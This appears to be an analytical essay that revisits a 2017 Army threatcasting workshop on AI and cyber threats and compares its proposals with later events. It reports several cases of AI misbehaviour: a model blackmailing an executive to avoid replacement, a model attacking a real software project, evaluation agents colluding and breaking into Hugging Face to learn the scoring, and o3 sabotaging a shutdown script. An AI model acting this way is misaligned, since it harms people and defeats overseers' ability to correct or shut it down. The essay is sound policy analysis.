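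The 2017 workshop also contributed to the imbalance. Sam Harris's talk was about losing control of superintelligent AI, and Gill's project became a "super AI" in the published story. The debate about superintelligence was useful too, because its participants have long asked what happens when an AI pursues a goal in ways its developers didn't intend.

### Vanatta's own questions

Vanatta gave the last of the six talks. Johnson and colleagues printed an unedited machine transcript of it, in which she appears to predict a world "where everything is censored", though she presumably said "sensored".

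She wanted to know whether secrecy could survive in such a world, and distinguished two kinds. Covert operations are meant to hide who was responsible, and clandestine ones to hide that anything happened at all. She asked the groups to apply this distinction to an adversary's preparations as well as to the attack. The thieves who robbed Binance seem to have kept their preparations clandestine for months, long enough to carry out the theft, but the theft itself didn't stay covert for long, since the FBI named a culprit within weeks.

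Vanatta next asked how leaders would make decisions at machine speed. People and machines turn data into information and then into knowledge, but in 2017 it still took human judgement to understand a situation well enough to decide what to do. She asked whether training could compress the 10,000 hours of practice that, according to the writer Malcolm Gladwell, it takes to master a field. She also wanted people to keep the tasks they are best at and hand everything else to machines. The spies of 2025 did a version of this, leaving most of the work to the AI, which could send several requests a second, and stepping in at only four to six important points in each operation. Defenders will find this harder to do, because an AI that mistakenly shuts down a hospital's network causes the same harm as an attack.

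Vanatta's last subject was old software. She borrowed the idea of a "programmer archaeologist" from a science fiction novel, evidently Vernor Vinge's *A Deepness in the Sky*, in which programmers dig through thousands of years of code that nobody can replace without wrecking civilization. She didn't expect software to reach that state by 2027, but she thought programmers were moving toward it by continuing to patch code they only half understood. AI can now do much of the work of digging through old code, for both attackers and defenders.

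She also told the participants she could "guarantee" that machines wouldn't take over the world in the next ten years. She has been right so far, with about five months left, but AI can attack people without instructions long before it can take over the world. She gave no argument for her guarantee, and probably only wanted to keep the groups focused on 2027.

### When nobody gives the order

Johnson and colleagues noted the rise of ransomware and briefly considered an AI that would gather information about someone "all on its own". It would then contact the person and use the information as leverage to obtain "subversive action rather than monetary payment".

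Researchers at Anthropic produced something very similar in a 2025 experiment. They gave AI models access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that an executive planned to replace the models and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 threatened in 96% of runs to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the plan. However, the researchers had deliberately left the models few other options.

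In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project while the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing it with internet access and without its cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to the project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says that no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person. The incident partly matches the 2017 passage, in which an AI also pressured someone for an action instead of money, but did so with personal secrets rather than invented people.

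That same month, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent AI evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. California has sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable.

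If California is right, this closely matches the carelessness in the third threat, though the attack didn't destabilize the country. The agents' motive fits none of the three threats. When the groups rolled for an adversary in 2017, the only options were a criminal organization and a state-sponsored one, so they couldn't have rolled an AI with its own goal.

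## What did they propose that people do, and has any of it been done?

In 2017, Vanatta and her co-authors proposed about two dozen steps, and the most useful are precautions an organization can take by itself. By the end of 2026, the Pentagon was adding AI to its cyber training, several US states had passed laws requiring AI developers to report serious incidents, and the United States and China were talking about AI. None of these closely follows the proposals, and there is no sign that the proposals caused them.

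### Who was supposed to do what

Johnson and colleagues based their list of steps partly on the gates the workshop groups wrote. They sorted the steps by who should take them, but mostly did not say which threat each step addresses. Two of the steps below, on phishing and industrial systems, come from Vanatta's column.

| Step | Who should take it | Main threat it answers | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
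| Teach ethics in AI courses | Universities | Careless development | Recommended |
| Build AI that monitors other AI | Universities, companies | Corrupted or faulty systems | Recommended |
| Define the signs of AI weapons work | Researchers | AI weapons factories | Needed before any treaty |
| Fund basic AI research | Government | A rival getting ahead | Recommended |
| Give tax credits for sharing computing time | Government, companies | A rival getting ahead | Raised as a question |
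| Train workers to use AI securely | Non-profits | Careless use | Recommended |
| Teach people to spot phishing | Individuals, employers | Break-ins through staff | Recommended |
| Limit any one person's access to data | Companies | Coercion of insiders | Recommended |
| Let blackmailed staff report safely | Companies | Coercion of insiders | Recommended |
| Add switches that disable AI | Companies | AI turned into a weapon | "Consider" |
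| Secure office and industrial systems together | Companies | Attacks on infrastructure | Recommended |
| Require disclosure of requests to use AI for harm | Governments | Coercion, weapons factories | "Explore and debate" |
| Register AI hardware | Government | AI weapons factories | "Explore and debate" |
| Create an international oversight body | Governments | AI weapons factories | "Explore" |
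| Keep human checks at ports and in staff vetting | Government | Attacks through automated systems | Recommended, with examples |

The recommendations get vaguer as the steps get harder. That is understandable, since 47 people can't draft a treaty in two days, but a legislator could do little with advice to explore and debate something. Some of the advice to individuals, such as "Trust your gut", is just as vague.

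The tax credit proposal is much more precise. American companies can claim a tax credit for their own research without sharing the results, while universities lack the data and computing power to do similar work. Johnson and colleagues asked whether a company like Amazon could instead earn credits for the computing time it gave to academic AI research. This would cost the government little if it replaced the existing credit, but it would then weaken companies' incentive to do their own research, which is odd given that Johnson and colleagues want the United States to develop advanced AI first. The closest thing done so far is a pilot programme that the US National Science Foundation launched in January 2024, in which companies contribute computing time to researchers, but not in exchange for tax credits.

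### What would help a blackmailed officer?

In "The Automatic Spy", another story from the 2017 workshop, an Air Force officer called Rahul has concealed a medical problem for which he should have lost his security clearance. Anti-technology activists have proof of this and want him to delete their records from government systems. He has enough access to do so and then alter the logs to hide it.

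Limits on access would help here. If deleting a record took two people, Rahul would need an accomplice. Security specialists already recommended such limits in 2017, so they are among the proposals Vanatta thought engineers might see as common sense.

Johnson and colleagues also wanted whistleblower programmes to protect people from blackmail. Rahul expects to lose his career and his pension if the Air Force learns the truth, so a confidential phone line wouldn't be enough for him. His employer would have to promise leniency to people who come forward early, and would sometimes have to keep someone who had lied on a form. That is a real drawback, but much of a blackmailer's power over an employee comes from what the employer would do. These protections wouldn't help Harriet, the blackmailed programmer, with her husband. US clearance rules already count prompt, voluntary disclosure in a person's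 favour, though they don't guarantee that the person keeps the clearance.

### Phishing, Pentagon training and comics

Vanatta's column suggested making people better at noticing spear-phishing, fraudulent emails written for a particular target. AI has since made this harder. People could once spot many of these emails by their clumsy spelling and vague greetings, but AI can write fluent messages that mention the target's colleagues and current projects. Staff now need habits that work even when they can't tell that an email is fake, such as phoning a known number before sending money.

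The Pentagon's new training is for a different group, its cybersecurity staff. *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Mark Gorak, a senior official in the department's technology office, announced in November that every cybersecurity role will now require training in AI. Gorak also wants to test job candidates on the tasks of the particular job, with a time limit so strict that they will need AI to finish. The department is short of 24,000 people in a cyber workforce of about 240,000.

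These are people whose job is security, whereas the 2017 report proposed that non-profits train the industrial workforce, and Vanatta wanted to reach people without a technical background. In the stories, attackers often look for such people, like the port worker who thinks he is talking to reporters. Better-trained specialists could limit the damage afterwards, but they would not be present during that conversation.

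Graphic stories are the most distinctive part of the case for training. "Engineering a Traitor" shows an officer's recruitment from his own point of view. A quarrel with colleagues, a gloomy news feed and a friendly stranger online each look harmless alone, and it would be hard to convey how they add up in a slide listing warning signs. The comic might also prompt commanders to talk to an officer who has become withdrawn.

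A vivid story can also teach people to look for the wrong thing. A soldier who expects an AI to spend a year isolating him may not recognize an ordinary approach, such as a well-paid offer to write a report for a consultancy he has never heard of. And a commander who suspects every lonely officer will isolate those officers further, which is what the adversary in the story wanted. The Army could test the comics cheaply by giving them to some units and a standard briefing to others, having a fake recruiter contact both groups a few months later, and counting how many soldiers in each group report it.

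### Machines and people as a second check

In most of the 2017 stories, a person discovers the attack, usually after it has succeeded. Johnson and colleagues asked why an advanced AI couldn't make the same connections as that person, but earlier. They suggested surrounding each important algorithm with others that check it, including an "ethics algorithm", a "social algorithm" to assess its effects on people, and a "detective algorithm". AI companies now routinely use AI models in a similar way, to monitor other models for misbehaviour.

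They also asked how to stop attackers from corrupting the detective, as the thieves do in the story of the currency exchange. Part of their answer was to have separate AIs inspect goods, receive them and handle security at ports, so that an attacker would have to fool all three. That works only if the systems are really different, because three copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake.

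They also proposed spot inspections at ports that rely on AI. But manual checks would barely have helped the port in the 2016 story about hacked refrigerators. A spare scanner, or spare parts stored at the port, would have helped more.

The shut-off switches were meant to disable an AI temporarily. This makes operators more willing to use them, since a false alarm takes the system offline for a few hours instead of destroying it. However, anyone who gets control of a switch can use it to attack a hospital or a power company. An AI may also resist being shut down. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged a shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. A switch therefore needs to be somewhere the AI can't reach.

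### Who should protect a private water company?

Vanatta's column focused on what communities and companies could do. She wrote that the main aim was to reduce the attack surface, through anything from small changes in people's habits to massive changes in business practice. Her profile on The Cipher Brief gives government a larger role, describing her job as bringing industry, universities and government agencies together to solve the Army's cyber problems. But cooperation alone doesn't settle who pays to secure a privately owned water system or who takes charge when somebody attacks it.

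On the same site, Francis Taylor, a former intelligence chief at the Department of Homeland Security, argued for federal leadership. In *We're The Government and We're Here to Help Protect Critical Infrastructure*, he called Washington's response to attacks on companies "inconsistent at best, and absent at worst". He wanted the department to lead partnerships in which companies and government share information about threats, including classified information. His model was the industry centres that already did this, such as one for oil and gas. He was obviously attached to his old department, but his argument is sensible, because a small utility that can fix its own software still can't find out by itself what a foreign intelligence service is planning.

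The case for relying on companies is also strong, because they own the equipment and know how it works. The Washington Post's *Why Empowering Private Companies to Fight Cybercrime Had to Happen* (August 2026) argued that technology is moving the centre of national security from government to the private sector, and that government has struggled to keep up with the speed and scale of the threats.

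Having more organizations help can also create confusion. *Who Is in Charge of Cyber Incidence Response in the Homeland*, an article published by the Army War College, attributes the poor handling of three major attacks to overlapping jurisdictions and policy gaps. Russian intelligence broke into the software company SolarWinds in 2019 and 2020, criminals hit the fuel supplier Colonial Pipeline with ransomware in 2021, and Change Healthcare suffered a data breach in 2024. Vanatta's column called for "diverse and interconnected" solutions, and these cases suggest that someone also has to be in charge of coordinating them.

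A Pentagon team is now working on this problem. According to Breaking Defense (2026), it plans to protect infrastructure by using roles that civil, federal and military organizations already have, much as they do in a natural disaster. The immediate worry is Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese hackers found in systems that supply water and other services to the public and to military bases. US officials think the hackers are preparing to cause disruption that would deter or slow an American response to a move against Taiwan. Vanatta saw infrastructure as an Army problem because of a similar danger.

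The Army Cyber Institute is also still working on infrastructure security. In 2026 a Stanford researcher who had previously run cyber policy at the National Security Council told Lawfare about a project with the Institute to secure infrastructure around Army installations. He warned that lessons from office computers don't transfer easily to operational technology, the systems that run physical equipment such as pumps and valves. An office can restart its computers overnight to install an update, but a power station can't stop a turbine as easily. This difference makes it hard to provide what Vanatta had asked for, which was security that covered both kinds of system.

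Her colleagues at the Institute began the Jack Voltaic exercises with companies before its futurists had recommended such cooperation in any threatcasting report. The idea for the exercises came from a workshop in April 2016, four months before the first threatcasting workshop at West Point. The bank Citi helped develop the first exercise, which examined how six kinds of infrastructure in New York City depended on one another. Its organizers wanted a format that local governments could reuse to rehearse their response to an attack.

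### Reporting, registration and oversight

In the 2017 report, Johnson and colleagues suggested that anyone whom a country or criminal group approaches about using AI for harm should have to report the approach, even before any harm occurs. A company could comply fairly easily, but Harriet would break the law by staying silent about the man on the train, which would give him one more thing to threaten her with. The rule would need an exception for people under coercion, or at least a generous deadline. It wouldn't have helped Gill, because his hosts never told him what they wanted.

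State laws are narrower and more practical. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, according to *New York RAISE Act*, published by The Paypers in November 2026. From 1 January 2027, New York will require them to report within 72 hours. Officials learn from these reports what has gone wrong at a developer, but the laws don't require a programmer to report an offer from a foreign spy.

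Registering hardware was only a topic for debate in 2017, but it may be the best answer to another problem in the report. The authors wrote that regulation or treaties couldn't begin until somebody had defined the signs of an AI weapons factory, and a large collection of specialized chips is a fairly good sign. The US government adopted a similar measure in October 2023, when President Biden's executive order told companies to report large computing clusters, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Even a complete hardware register wouldn't detect a spy who misuses a finished model.

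No international body can yet inspect AI projects to check that nobody is turning them into weapons. Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States had announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. A channel for incidents could stop a misunderstanding from becoming a crisis, but it would not let either country check what the other is building.

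### Can a country win the race and share the results?

Johnson and colleagues wanted an international organization to oversee AI, but they also concluded that the United States had to be first. Otherwise, they reasoned, a rival would control the supply. Americans could then either ban the rival's AI until they had their own, and fall behind economically, or use it and try to add safety and morality afterwards, which they thought "never works well". This argument is serious because a country that depends on a rival's technology has little influence over how that technology behaves.

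The case for oversight is that every country can make the same argument about every other, and then all of them rush. One way to reconcile oversight with speed is to win first and then negotiate from strength. The Manhattan Project, which the authors use as their model for public funding, shows how that can turn out. The United States built the atomic bomb first and in 1946 offered to put atomic energy under international control through the Baruch Plan. Its lead gave it something to offer, but also gave the Soviet Union a reason to distrust the offer. The Soviet Union, which was working on its own bomb, refused and tested one in 1949. By the time international inspectors started work, several countries had nuclear weapons.

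The authors' support for open research causes a similar difficulty, because people planning an attack can also use what is released. The authors wanted government money to encourage sharing, which also has a safety benefit because outsiders who can examine a system may find dangers that its developer missed. Yet in their chapter on weapons factories, they count the data that Google and Facebook had released among the trends that bring weaponized AI closer.

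The authors don't separate kinds of research, though doing so would help. Researchers can usually publish a method for detecting a corrupted AI without much risk, but a developer that releases a highly capable model can't take it back if a criminal gets it. Some cases will remain hard, because a description of how to find a weakness is useful to both attackers and defenders.

### Warning people without frightening them

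Johnson and colleagues wanted a "counter-narrative" that would explain the benefits of AI before its use became universal. They feared that exaggerated talk of job losses, which they blamed on the media and on companies that profit from retraining workers, could turn the public against AI and leave the country behind. They wanted this even though the report contains some alarming stories, including one in which a Nigerian mother loses her baby after AI doctors fail to treat him, and then finds that babies are dying across Nigeria.

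The strongest version of their proposal is a request for accuracy, which they compare to locking the front door at night instead of barricading the family inside with weapons. People who hear only about disasters will make poor decisions, just like people who hear only about benefits.

But the report also calls people's immediate trust in digital technology "disconcerting and troublesome", and a campaign about how much AI will help them could easily increase that trust. If the AI then failed, people would have reason to distrust both the technology and the campaign, especially if they learned that an army had helped write it. Specific information would be safer. The doctor in Taiwan who wonders how often her medical AI has been wrong would find a published error rate more useful than an article about the promise of AI in medicine.
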